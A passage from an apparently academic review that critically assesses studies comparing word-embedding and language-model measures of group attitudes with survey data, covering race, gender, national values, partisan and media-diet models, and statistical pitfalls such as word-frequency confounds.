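Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks, to rate 59 everyday items on scales from 0 to 100. The items included occupations, foods, clothes, kinds of music and first names. Respondents rated, for example, how feminine or masculine a steak is, and other scales ran from white to African American and from working class to upper class. Because the respondents were not a random sample, the researchers reweighted the sample so that its mix of race, education and sex matched the population's, a method called post-stratification. They then correlated the items' average ratings with their scores on the matching axis.

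The comparison covered four sets of vectors, trained on news, web pages, Wikipedia and scanned books. The correlations with the survey lay between 0.78 and 0.90 for gender and between 0.40 and 0.60 for class. For race, they ranged from 0.17 with the books to 0.70 with the news. The choice of corpus therefore mattered much more for race than for gender, and a researcher without survey data would not have known to choose the news vectors.

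Kozlowski and colleagues also checked whether the news vectors put pairs of items in the same order as the survey ratings, using pairs whose ratings clearly differed. On the race axis, the vectors ordered every pair of first names correctly but only 51.8% of the pairs of clothes, about the rate expected by chance. The names were easy to order because the researchers had picked ones typical of either Black or white Californians, whereas respondents saw little racial difference between clothes. The other items were also chosen for contrast, so words picked at random would probably give lower correlations.

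The ratings record what people associate with a thing, which can differ from the facts about it. Music historians trace techno to Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s, but the respondents rated it as white, and it scored as white on the news vectors too. The vectors succeeded in reproducing the survey result, but that result concerns connotations rather than values. A person who rates opera as upper class may think well or badly of either opera or the upper class.

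### Fifty-seven kinds of people

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, ran a broader test. They chose 57 kinds of people, such as judges, mothers, teenagers and bullies, and had 247 American respondents on Mechanical Turk rate them on 17 dimensions. Three were the classic dimensions of the semantic differential: good or bad, powerful or powerless, and active or inactive. Others were age, gender and the share of such people who belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups. The remaining seven measured how strongly each kind of person brings to mind a particular institution, such as the family, politics or medicine. Each respondent rated four kinds of people, so each kind received about 15 ratings. With so few ratings, some of the disagreement between the vectors and the survey must come from noise in the survey.

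Joseph and Morgan tried twelve public sets of vectors, several lists of axis words and several formulas for placing a word on an axis. They also added three older collections of ratings, including one on the gender of 287 occupations. The correlation between text scores and ratings averaged 0.32 across all these combinations. This is far below the 0.9 that Kozlowski and colleagues reached for gender, mainly because the average includes many topics on which vectors do badly, as well as some poor choices of method.

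Choosing a worse set of vectors could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but nine of the twelve sets gave the highest correlation on at least one dimension. Changing the formula made little difference, and the axis words usually mattered little too. The one large exception was gender, where taking the words from the ends of the survey's own scale, which may seem natural, lowered the correlation by about 0.5 compared with using "he" and "she".

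Accuracy depended most on the dimension being measured. It was higher on dimensions where the average ratings were more widely spread, with a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and spread. Vectors did well on gender and on links to institutions, and badly on race. Joseph and Morgan point out that an earlier study by Garg and colleagues found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

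There is a simple statistical reason to expect this. Suppose that each text score equals the survey rating plus an error that has nothing to do with the rating. If s is the standard deviation of the ratings and e the standard deviation of the error, the expected correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

In the survey by Kozlowski and colleagues, the standard deviation of the racial ratings was 32.46 for first names and 4.68 for clothes. If the vectors' estimates were typically off by 10 points for both, their correlation with the survey would be 0.96 for names but 0.42 for clothes, because the ratings of clothes vary less.

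The spread also depends on which words the researcher picks. Joseph and Morgan's list contained "mother", "father", "sister" and "brother", which are as far apart on gender as words can be. It also contained "Asian", "Arab" and "Hispanic", but they left out the race question for these words because respondents in a pilot had found it confusing. This removed the words that would have spread the race ratings most. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of heavily racialised and ungendered words might have reversed the result, so their finding does not show that text contains little about race.

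However, a second survey suggests that the spread of ratings doesn't depend only on which words were on the list. Joseph and Morgan asked 402 other people questions such as whether a mother is most likely to also be an adult, a sister, a son or a lady. The dimensions that mattered more in these choices tended to have a wide spread of ratings. Vectors may match surveys best on distinctions that people often use to sort one another into groups.

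### Why "75% correct" is flattering

Joseph and Morgan also looked at single beliefs, such as the age people associate with boys. For each belief, they listed the other kinds of people whom respondents clearly placed higher or lower on the same dimension, and counted how many the vectors put on the correct side. The average was 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. For beliefs near the ends of a scale, it was almost 100%. The vectors ranked the stereotypes linking "thug" and "criminal" with Black people perfectly, but did poorly on the perceived race of liberals. Joseph and Morgan could not explain that failure, and the factors they examined accounted for only about a third of the variation in accuracy.

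The 74.9% comes from the best method for each dimension, which Joseph and Morgan identified by its correlation with the same survey. This inflates the figure, because a method can rank first partly by luck. Suppose that 60 methods had no relation to the survey. With 56 kinds of people (Joseph and Morgan dropped "police officer" because some sets of vectors lack two-word terms), each method's correlation would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of 60 independent methods would then reach about 0.31 on average. Real methods overlap heavily, so luck still raises the best correlation, but by less than this.

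A fairer test would pick the method using half of the kinds of people and measure its accuracy on the other half. Even that test would overestimate the accuracy for most uses. Someone who studies the year 1900, or a language community that nobody has surveyed, has no ratings for picking the best method, and should expect a result closer to the average of 0.32 than to the best results.

### News comments and a questionnaire in Luxembourg

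Luxembourg has three official languages, and people argue a good deal about their place in society. In *Attitudes Toward Multilingualism in Luxembourg*, Purschke (2020) compared this public debate with people's answers to a questionnaire. Purschke trained word vectors on about 544,000 reader comments posted on the news site RTL.lu between 2008 and 2018, and collected 1,832 usable completed questionnaires through a language research app.

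Purschke measured how close each language's name was to other words, rather than building a value axis. The table shows two of these measurements beside related survey questions. The percentages combine the answers "agree" and "somewhat yes".

| Language | Survey: belongs to Luxembourg | Text: cosine with "Luxembourg" | Survey: important tool in everyday life | Text: cosine with "everyday life" |
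|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourgish | 98% | 0.37 | 98% | 0.23 |
| French | 79% | 0.30 | 78% | 0.24 |
| German | 73% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.19 |
| English | 39% | 0.28 | 38% | 0.27 |
| Portuguese | 49% | 0.27 | 7% | 0.09 |

For the first question, the two orders agree except for English and Portuguese, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. With only five languages, chance would produce a match at least this good about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). For everyday life, the rank correlation is only 0.3, because English comes first in the text and fourth in the survey. Purschke reads the text order as a sign that commenters discuss the growing presence of English and say little about German. That is plausible, but it means that closeness measures how much people talk about a language in a given context. The method also leaves much room for interpretation. Luxembourgish has two words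 for "the public", and the closest language was Luxembourgish for the word of Romance origin and English for the word of Germanic origin.

Purschke interprets closeness between word vectors only as a sign that the words turn up in similar discussions. He points out that the vector for "Luxembourg" is closer to "dictatorship" than to "democracy", although the country is a democracy. He also found cases where text and survey conflict. Most respondents said that people should stick to the official spelling rules, but the comments are full of spelling mistakes. The comments show what people do and the survey shows what they think they ought to do, so this conflict doesn't mean that either measurement is wrong.

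Both sources also overrepresent Luxembourgish speakers, so some of the agreement between them may come only from drawing on the same group. The app was in Luxembourgish, and more than 90% of its users were native speakers, although nearly half of Luxembourg's residents are foreigners.

### From one society to many

The comparisons so far concern the order of items within one country. Estimating how countries differ is harder, and the formula above suggests one reason. Countries often differ less on a single topic than topics differ from each other, so the same error in the text scores is larger relative to the differences being estimated.

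In *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained regional word vectors on 2018 tweets from 143 countries and 51 US territories. They compared the gender bias in these vectors with 23 international statistics on gender gaps in education, politics, economics and health, seven such statistics for the United States, and seven results from the World Values Survey. They report that gender gaps correlate with the bias in the vectors.

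Most of these yardsticks, though, are facts about men's and women's lives, not opinions. If few women in a country sit in parliament, its tweets about politicians will mostly be about men, whatever the writers think of this. Vectors pick up such facts well, since occupations' word associations closely match their actual share of women, as mentioned earlier. Only the seven survey results bear on what people value. Wealth and internet access also tend to vary with gender gaps, so one needs to control for both before attributing a correlation to attitudes. Among 30 international comparisons, chance would produce 1.5 "significant" results on average at the usual 5% level.

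Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared gender associations in the word vectors of 25 languages with results from a reaction-time test like the one with flowers and insects, rather than with a survey. Someone may be quick to pair women with family and still reject the idea that women belong at home, so even a close match with this test would be weak evidence of how people would answer a survey.

Silva (2020), in *Online Social Imaginary*, made the most direct comparison with survey answers. He trained vectors for more than 50 countries on tweets, with or without Wikipedia articles, and compared them with answers to 24 questions from the World Values Survey. For each question, he chose a target word and two short lists of words to compare it with. To estimate how important religion is in people's lives, for example, he measured whether "religion" was closer to "good", "great" and "important" or to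 "bad", "useless" and "optional".

Silva first checked whether the text score and the survey score had the same sign. For several topics, including family and friends, they did in more than 90% of the countries. But people nearly everywhere value their family and friends, so this test measures what the countries share, and it would come out almost as well if each country's text score were compared with another country's survey score.

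The correlations across countries are more informative, and most are weak. In the most successful version, which combined tweets and Wikipedia in each country's own language, 5 of the 24 correlations were positive and statistically significant. Chance would produce fewer than one, so the vectors contain some information about national differences. Correlations were highest for religion, at up to 0.69, but the higher figures tend to come from fewer countries. For the importance of religion, the correlation was 0.54 with tweets alone, which covered 17 countries, and 0.40 over about 50 countries once Silva added Wikipedia.

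Even on religion, the choice of word can change a country's position completely. Spain had one of the five highest scores for "god", along with Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and India, but one of the lowest for "religion". Spanish speakers may simply use "Dios" a lot in friendly exclamations.

Another difficulty is that Silva's word list for abortion counts "life" as an approving word, although opponents of abortion call themselves "pro-life". The correlation for this question was weakly positive with tweets alone and weakly negative when Wikipedia was added. Silva suggests this is because Wikipedia's neutral articles differ from the heated argument on Twitter, but the word list could also be the cause.

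To see what else might explain the text scores, Silva regressed them on the survey score, population, national income, tourism receipts, internet use, the number of secure servers, six measures of scientific publishing and the region of the world. The survey score was rarely significant, but the test was too demanding. With 14 regions, the regression had about 25 predictors for at most roughly 57 countries, which leaves little chance of detecting a modest effect. Controlling for region also removes real cultural differences, such as those between Northern Europe and Latin America. The regressions therefore cannot show whether the vectors capture values or some other difference between rich and poor countries.

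### When rare names look disliked

The right control can also be decisive. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) compared 214 metropolitan areas in the United States, using 1.12 billion tweets. Many areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers trained a common set on tweets from all areas and then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the word embedding association test on each area's vectors, using names typical of white and Black Americans and pleasant and unpleasant words. A high score means that Black names are closer to the unpleasant words.

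They compared the scores with five measures. The first is implicit bias, measured by a reaction-time test with faces. The second is explicit bias, which is how much warmer people say they feel towards white than towards Black Americans. The third and fourth are racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action, both taken from surveys. The fifth is residential segregation, measured as the share of one group that would have to move to end it. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which in the first row are the same as correlations.

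| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All the figures in the first two rows are statistically significant. The standard controls were poverty, population size and density, education, the rural share of households and the part of the country. A researcher who used only these controls could have concluded that the language of an area's tweets predicts its prejudice.

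However, three of the correlations have the wrong sign. Areas with more racial resentment had tweets with less apparent bias against Black names. No figure is significant in the last row, where the only control is the share of Black names among the test's names that appear in an area's tweets.

A name's word-vector score can reflect how common the name is rather than how people feel about those who bear it. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name may therefore end up near the negative words even if nobody has written anything unkind about the people who bear it.

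A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Each word's vector has three numbers: how favourable the word's contexts are, how common the word is, and whether it is a name. Pleasant words are both more favourable and more common than unpleasant ones, so the axis might be (4, 3, 0). In an area with many Black residents, a typical Black name is common and has the vector (0, 3, 4), so its score is 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36. In an area with few Black residents, the same name is rare and has the vector (0, −3, 4), so it scores −0.36. The first number is 0 in both areas because people write about the name's bearers in equally neutral ways. If a typical white name is common everywhere and scores 0.36, the test shows no bias in the first area and a gap of 0.72 in the second.

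The frequency of Black names depends strongly on the Black share of an area's population, which is related to the survey measures for other reasons. That share may also explain why the correlations have opposite signs. Implicit bias is averaged over all respondents, so it will tend to be higher where few of them are Black. Opposition to affirmative action is averaged over white respondents only, who may oppose it more where the Black population is larger. A score that mainly measures how rare Black names are would then correlate positively with implicit bias and negatively with opposition to affirmative action.

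The evidence is stronger for some yardsticks than for others. For segregation, the coefficient is −0.12 with each of the three sets of controls, but it is statistically significant only with the standard set. With only 214 areas, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small remaining relation. Still, most of the original correlations were small (0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variation), and little of them remains.

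This finding contradicts the earlier argument by Kozlowski and colleagues that a word's position changes when people use it differently, but hardly changes when they just use it more or less often. If frequency also affects position, comparisons between groups that write about a topic to different degrees could be misleading. In Silva's study of religion, for example, people in religious countries probably mention God more often, which could raise the word's score even if they don't speak of God more warmly. Silva didn't control for word frequency, so we can't tell from his results how much of the correlation is due to it.

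The problem is not difficult to correct. Van Loon and colleagues recommend counting how often the target words occur in each corpus and controlling for it, or using methods that remove the influence of frequency from the vectors. They tested only word2vec, and frequency may affect other kinds of vectors to a different degree. More worryingly, their standard controls did not reveal the problem, so other distortions that are still unknown could also go undetected.

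### Axes fitted to ratings

To predict survey answers, researchers now often ask a large language model instead of computing a score from word vectors. But in the 90-society comparison of everyday norms described earlier, these models had the same main weakness as word vectors, capturing differences between behaviours far better than differences between societies. Word vectors remain useful for studying the texts themselves. Recent work has replaced the hand-picked axis words, which caused problems for Joseph and Morgan and for Silva.

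The supervised semantic differential takes words that people have already rated and finds the direction among their vectors that best predicts the ratings. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, applied it to Polish, English and French. They used existing ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is) for 4,905 Polish, 13,915 English and 1,031 French words. The Polish and English words also had ratings for dominance (the feeling of being in control).

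Sikora and colleagues repeatedly fitted the axis on some of the words and tested it on the others, so that it was never tested on the ratings used to fit it. The axes predicted ratings far better than chance in every case. With vectors trained on one language at a time, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.81 in Polish and 0.77 in English for valence, and 0.66 and 0.58 for arousal. This confirms, with thousands of words instead of 59, the older finding that vectors contain much of what people associate with words in their own language. The gap between valence and arousal also fits Joseph and Morgan's result that vectors reflect whether people are seen as good or bad more accurately than whether they are seen as active or inactive.

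Sikora and colleagues compared languages using word vectors that others had already rotated into a shared space with the help of word translations. They fitted axes for valence, arousal and dominance in each language, then took the cosine between matching axes. For valence, the cosine is 1 if pleasant and unpleasant words are arranged in exactly the same way in both languages. For English and Polish, the 95% confidence interval for the cosine was 0.87 to 0.89 for valence, 0.79 to 0.82 for arousal and 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance. Comparisons with French gave lower values for valence, between 0.64 and 0.80.

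Two shuffling tests help interpret these numbers. The first randomly reassigns the ratings to words within each language, to show how similar two meaningless axes would be. The real axes were much more similar than that. The second pools the rated words of both languages, randomly divides them into two groups of the original sizes and fits an axis to each. If the real axes are less alike than these random ones, the languages differ by more than chance. But the second test assumes that the two word lists are comparable. The English list is more than ten times as long as the French one, and a list with more words for illness or food could produce a different axis even if both peoples felt the same about everything.

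To find out how two axes differ, the method subtracts one from the other and looks for groups of words that lie in the resulting direction. For arousal, the Polish side had words for killing and illness, while the English side had words for sightseeing and bright colours. Sikora and colleagues suggest that arousal may be tied more closely to physical danger in Polish and to leisure and visual appeal in English. They present this as a hypothesis for experiments to test, and the evidence supports no more than that, because other groups of words, such as Polish towns, American counties and Québécois surnames, clearly have nothing to do with emotion. One English group, with words such as "unblocking" and "indeffed", looks like the jargon of Wikipedia administrators.

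The study also does not show whether text can predict how groups differ. Each axis was fitted to ratings in its own language, so a difference between two axes may come from the raters as well as the texts. Testing the texts alone would require fitting an axis to one group's ratings, applying it to another group's corpus, and checking whether it predicts where the second group's ratings differ from the first's.

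## Can a model trained on one group's text predict which claims the group accepts?

A value axis scores a word such as "tax", but survey questions are about whole claims, for instance that the rich should pay more tax. A language model can process a whole sentence, so a researcher can train one on a group's texts and use it to estimate what share of the group would accept a claim. Several teams have tried this since 2020. Their models do better than chance, but it is often unclear whether they have learned what distinguishes the group or only what most people anywhere would say.

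### Wikipedia sentences as accepted claims

Tian and colleagues built separate models for English, Chinese and Japanese speakers. A model needs many examples of accepted and rejected claims to learn which claims a group accepts. Tian and colleagues assumed that a language's Wikipedia as a whole represents the views of that language's speakers, so they collected sentences from articles on politics, food, sport, history and social issues and labelled them all as accepted.

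Each rejected claim is a sentence with one adjective replaced by its opposite. The sentence "Making safe abortion legal and accessible reduces maternal deaths" contains four adjectives, so it yields four rejected claims, including one about making abortion illegal. A filter based on common word sequences was meant to avoid nonsense such as "Old York". There were 292,444 accepted claims in English, 57,904 in Chinese and 25,039 in Japanese, with the same number of rejected claims in each language.

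Tian and colleagues then took three copies of multilingual BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and fine-tuned each copy (continued its training) on text in one language. Each copy learned to tell original sentences from altered ones, giving its answer as a number between 0 and 1. They read this number as the share of the group that agrees, so they take a score of 0.79 from the Chinese model to mean that 79% of Chinese speakers would accept the claim.

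This reading is hard to justify because every training example was labeled 0 or 1, so the models never received a claim on which a group is divided. The score estimates the probability that a sentence is original rather than altered, and a score of 0.5 may only mean that the model couldn't classify the sentence.

### Why the sentences had to be translated and translated back

Original and altered sentences differ only in an adjective, and automatic replacement often produces slightly odd wording. The first models could therefore tell the sentences apart by learning to spot odd adjectives, without learning anything about the content. They did extremely well on sentences from Wikipedia but much worse on text from elsewhere.

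Back-translation removes most of these traces. A program translates a sentence into another language and back, which changes the wording throughout but mostly keeps the meaning. Tian and colleagues translated the English sentences through German, the Chinese ones through Japanese and the Japanese ones through Chinese. They back-translated both the original and the altered sentences, because otherwise the models could have learned to recognise translated text.

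Models trained without back-translation had F1 scores of 85 for altered sentences and 89 for original ones when the test sentences were like those in training. These scores fell to 68 and 65 when both the altered and original sentences had gone through translation. Models trained on back-translated sentences scored between 87 and 96 on every version of the test. These models could not depend on the odd wording, but the results don't show what they depended on instead.

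### The test on opinions from Reddit

Tian and colleagues took their test claims from Reddit sentences containing "IMO" or "IMHO" (in my opinion, in my humble opinion). Volunteers picked 128 claims from more than 2,000 candidates, and online services translated them into Chinese and Japanese. Twenty people per group judged each claim. They answered 1 if they mostly agreed, and 0 if they mostly disagreed or didn't know what the claim was about. The researchers also included obvious facts, such as that cheese is a dairy product, and discarded the answers of anyone who disagreed with one.

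The table shows how well three kinds of model matched the raters. The first three columns give the within-group correlations, and the last three give the correlations with the differences between two groups.

| | English | Chinese | Japanese | English minus Chinese | Chinese minus Japanese | Japanese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
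| Trained without back-translation | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Trained with back-translation | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

For each language, the plain language model is a version of GPT-2 that scores a claim by the average likelihood of its words. Back-translation roughly doubled the within-group correlations, and all six figures in the last row are statistically significant. The English model was trained on almost twelve times as many sentences as the Japanese one but did no better, so more text of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

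Over all 128 claims, the models' predicted differences between Chinese and Japanese raters correlated with the actual differences at only 0.20. The models came unusually close on the claim about the free market, predicting 79% for the Chinese and 15% for the Japanese (the raters' figures were 72% and 17%).

### Is 0.4 a high correlation?

Tian, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2021) describe their result as "high correlation with human judgements" in *Identifying Distributional Perspectives from Colingual Groups*, the published version of the study. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variance in the raters' answers (0.4 squared), and the correlations for differences between groups account for 4% to 12%.

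Across the 128 claims, the Chinese and Japanese raters' answers correlated with each other at 0.49. The Chinese answers therefore predicted the Japanese answers better than the model trained on Japanese Wikipedia did, and the same holds in reverse. With so few claims, the gap could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.41 runs from about 0.25 to 0.54. The English raters' answers correlated at only 0.26 with the Chinese answers and 0.29 with the Japanese answers, so the models predicted both groups better than the English answers did.

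One might object that twenty raters are too few for any model to reach a high correlation, since each group's share has a standard error of up to 0.11. However, errors of this size matter little if the shares differ widely from claim to claim, and they seem to have done so. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was between 0.53 and 0.61 within the groups. If we treat alpha (α) as the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is

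reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With 20 raters and an alpha of 0.53, the reliability of the average rating is 0.96, so a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.98 (the square root of 0.96). Even with an alpha of only 0.1, it would reach 0.83. Random error in the ratings therefore explains little of the shortfall. Systematic error may explain more, because the raters were people who do small tasks online, and those rating in English all lived in the United States.

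### What the models learned about each group

Tian and colleagues didn't test any model on another group's raters, which would have shown directly how much of its success was specific to its own group. The published figures allow a rough estimate, though. If all the scores are equally spread out, then

r_diff = (r_own − r_other) / √[(1 − r_raters)(1 − r_models)]

Here r_diff is the correlation for differences between two groups, r_own is the two models' average correlation with their own raters, and r_other is their average correlation with each other's raters. The last two terms are the correlation between the two groups of raters and the correlation between the two models' scores. On other Reddit claims, covering sixteen topics, the correlation between the two models' scores averaged only 0.12 to 0.17.

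Solving for r_other gives about 0.27 for Chinese and Japanese, 0.19 for English and Chinese, and 0.12 for Japanese and English. All three are lower than the correlations of about 0.4 with the models' own raters, so the models seem to contain some information specific to each language.

This information may reflect the quality of a translation rather than anyone's views. Suppose the Chinese translation of a claim is garbled and the Japanese one is fine. Chinese raters who can't understand the claim will answer 0, as instructed, and the Chinese model may give it a low score because it resembles an altered sentence. The model will then correctly predict that Chinese raters agree less than Japanese raters, although the two groups may hold the same view. Separate answers for "disagree" and "don't know" would have helped to rule this out.

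The altered sentences raise a similar doubt, because an encyclopedia mostly states facts, and swapping an adjective will often produce a falsehood rather than an opinion that the group rejects. For example, changing "Mount Fuji is a high mountain" to "Mount Fuji is a low mountain" produces a claim that people everywhere would reject. Many of the original sentences also describe views without endorsing them, so an article that explains a dictator's doctrine adds that doctrine to the claims the group supposedly accepts.

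The models may therefore have learned mainly what sounds false in a language. They beat the plain language model, so they were not just detecting unusual wording. But the average likelihood of a claim's words is a crude measure of whether it sounds true, since any rare word lowers it. A better check would be to train the same kind of model on articles unrelated to values, such as articles on chemistry or railways. If that model matched the raters just as well, general plausibility would explain the original models' success.

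This uncertainty also affects what we can conclude from the models' predictions about claims that no raters have judged. On 50 claims about marriage, the English and Chinese models' scores correlated at −0.10, and Tian and colleagues take such results to suggest that the two groups hold contrasting views. However, with only 50 claims, a correlation of −0.10 could easily arise by chance. Two models that both predict badly will also disagree with each other, even if the groups agree.

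### Republicans and Democrats on Twitter

Comparing communities that share a language avoids the problem of translation. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats, with about 4.76 million tweets for each party. They inferred each user's party from the politicians that user followed. To be classed as a Democrat, for example, a user had to follow at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones.

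They checked the models against an April 2020 survey of 3,080 adults from the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys of voters. Respondents had rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as feminists and big business, from 0 (unfavourable) to 100 (favourable). The tweets ended on the day the survey began. For each name, the researchers had both models complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A separate program classified each completion as negative, neutral or positive, and the average was the party's score for that name. The researchers then tested whether the party with the higher score was also the party whose members gave the higher rating in the survey.

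| Method | Correct, out of 30 items |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| Model trained on the tweets from scratch | 90.7% |
| Averaging the sentiment of tweets that contain the surname or group name | 93.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie, told to answer as a Democrat or Republican | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.3% |

The 97.3% figure is an average over five runs with the best of four prompt phrasings. It corresponds to about 29 correct items, only one more than a simple search of the tweets got right. With just the name as a prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 84.7%, worse than the search. Jiang and colleagues found that 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's were copies of tweets in the training data. The models were therefore partly retrieving tweets, which makes it less surprising that the search did nearly as well.

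Still, this tests the difference between two groups, which is harder to predict. The test is an easy one of its kind, because most people could say which party prefers Donald Trump without a model. The fine-tuned model regularly got only one item wrong, "White people", on which the parties' ratings differed by only 5.9 points. The Republican model was also more negative about public figures overall. If this tone extended to the other items, it would have pushed the answer towards "Democrats", which was correct for 21 of the 30 items.

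The test also ignores how large the differences are. A model that put the parties one point apart on Joe Biden would score as well as one that put them 60 points apart. *CommunityLM* therefore shows that models trained on tweets can predict the direction of well-known partisan differences, but not that they can estimate what share of a party holds a view. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes training such models for individual states, cities and electoral districts. That would be much harder, because neighbouring districts usually differ less than the two parties do and each district has fewer tweets to train on.

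### Models of what people read

People's views may also depend on the text they read. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted BERT models, each to a week of coronavirus coverage by one outlet: CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio (NPR). Each model was trained on about 384 articles on average. They then compared the models with Pew Research Center surveys from spring 2020, in which people had named their main source of news.

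The researchers turned each survey question into a sentence with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses is ___ to deal with the outbreak. To score the answer "necessary", they added up the probabilities of "necessary" and its synonyms, then divided by the probability that the original BERT gave to "necessary". The division is meant to isolate the effect of the week's news on the model.

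The scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of each audience that chose the answer, but at only 0.19 without the synonyms. BERT without any training on the outlets' news reached 0.27, so at least part of what such models predict does not depend on a particular audience's media diet.

The correlation of 0.46 covers 256 data points, from 32 questions with two answers each and four audiences. These points are far from independent, because a high share for one answer usually means a low share for the other, and an answer that is popular with everyone counts once for each audience. The correlation therefore mixes agreement about which answers are popular in general with agreement about how the audiences differ. Chu and colleagues also report correlations for single outlets, such as 0.54 for the New York Times and 0.38 for Fox News, but each of these is calculated within a single audience, so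 it doesn't isolate the differences between audiences either. A test of whether the Fox News model captures Fox News viewers in particular would be whether it predicts their answers better than the CNN model does.

In a second comparison, with 24 months of surveys on consumer confidence, the correlation was only 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the country's economy had been doing, but −0.27 for questions about how the respondents' own finances had changed. This pattern makes sense, because people don't need the news to know whether they are better off than last year. The surveys hadn't asked people where they got their news, so Chu and colleagues inferred it from age, sex, region and education. This crude matching may have weakened all the correlations.

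### Following one population from week to week

Researchers can also compare a group with itself at another time. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024) used 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British users. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, separately on the tweets from each of 35 weeks between November 2019 and June 2020. They gave each fine-tuned version a question about people's mood that the polling company YouGov asks every week, and recorded the probability of answers such as "scared" and "happy".

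The researchers first ran a check that would also have been useful in the other studies. They trained the model on mixtures of happy and sad tweets, from all happy to all sad in eleven steps. The probability of the answer "sad" rose almost linearly with the share of sad tweets. This shows that the training text affects the model's answers, at least for simple emotions.

On the real tweets, the estimates for "scared", "sad", "happy", "frustrated", "bored" and "energetic" rose and fell with the YouGov figures. Fear peaked in both when the government announced the first lockdown. The estimate of disapproval of the government also followed YouGov's figures closely. The estimates for views of Boris Johnson and the National Health Service agreed only moderately with YouGov's, and there were just nine monthly surveys to compare. But the estimate for "optimistic" tended to rise when fewer people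 told YouGov they felt optimistic, and this negative correlation was strong. A conventional program that sorts tweets by emotion made the same error, which suggests that the cause is how people write about optimism on Twitter, not the language model.

The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Ahnert and colleagues smoothed the series over three weeks, which makes neighbouring weeks alike, but then tested for chance by shuffling the dates as if the weeks were independent. They are careful not to read the probabilities as shares of the population, because the model's original training determines how probable "happy" is compared with "sad". Only changes over time are meaningful, because the original training is the same in every week. The same caution applies to the scores of Tian and colleagues, whose three models started from the same BERT but produced answers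 in different languages, which BERT may not handle equally well.

### Newer models and their yardsticks

Since 2024, researchers have fine-tuned larger models on community texts, but few have checked them against polls of the same community. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) fine-tuned models on Reddit communities and tested them with questionnaires. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answer key, which it based on its reading of the posts, so a good result shows agreement with GPT-4o and not necessarily with the members. *VASTU* (2026) trained separate models for 15 Reddit communities to predict which comments the members approve of. Upvotes are real behaviour, but members may upvote a comment because it is funny and not because they accept what it claims.

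*Modular Pluralism* (2024) did use polls. It fine-tuned six small models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. The small models commented on each question from a collection of American surveys. A larger model then chose the comment that best fitted a group, such as Democrats or people with a low income, and used it to predict the group's most common answer. With ChatGPT as the larger model, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4% on average, and from 45.7% to 54.0% for groups defined by party. The larger gain for parties makes sense because the texts came from political camps. But ChatGPT achieved most of this accuracy without any community text, and the 2024 version was far weaker than current models, which may gain less from such help.

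Other researchers train on survey answers instead of community texts. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, 2025) reports that this reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and that it also worked for surveys and groups not in the training data. This is useful for planning surveys, but it no longer tests whether a group's texts reveal its views. The central weakness also remains, since *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested several kinds of fine-tuning and found that language models get close to the average human answer but rarely reproduce the pattern of differences between groups.

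Another approach treats each writer as a survey respondent. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the age group, other characteristics and voting behaviour of individual social media users from their accounts before the 2020 American presidential election. Post-stratification then corrects for groups over-represented online. A model fine-tuned on pooled tweets can't be corrected in this way, because nobody can tell afterwards whose tweets shaped a given answer.

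### Training on nothing but the group's own text

All the fine-tuned models above began as general models trained on text by many kinds of people. This general training improves their predictions. In *CommunityLM*, models trained only on the partisan tweets got about two fewer items right than the fine-tuned ones, probably because they had less information about the people in question. But it also means that a fine-tuned model's predictions partly reflect text from outside the group.

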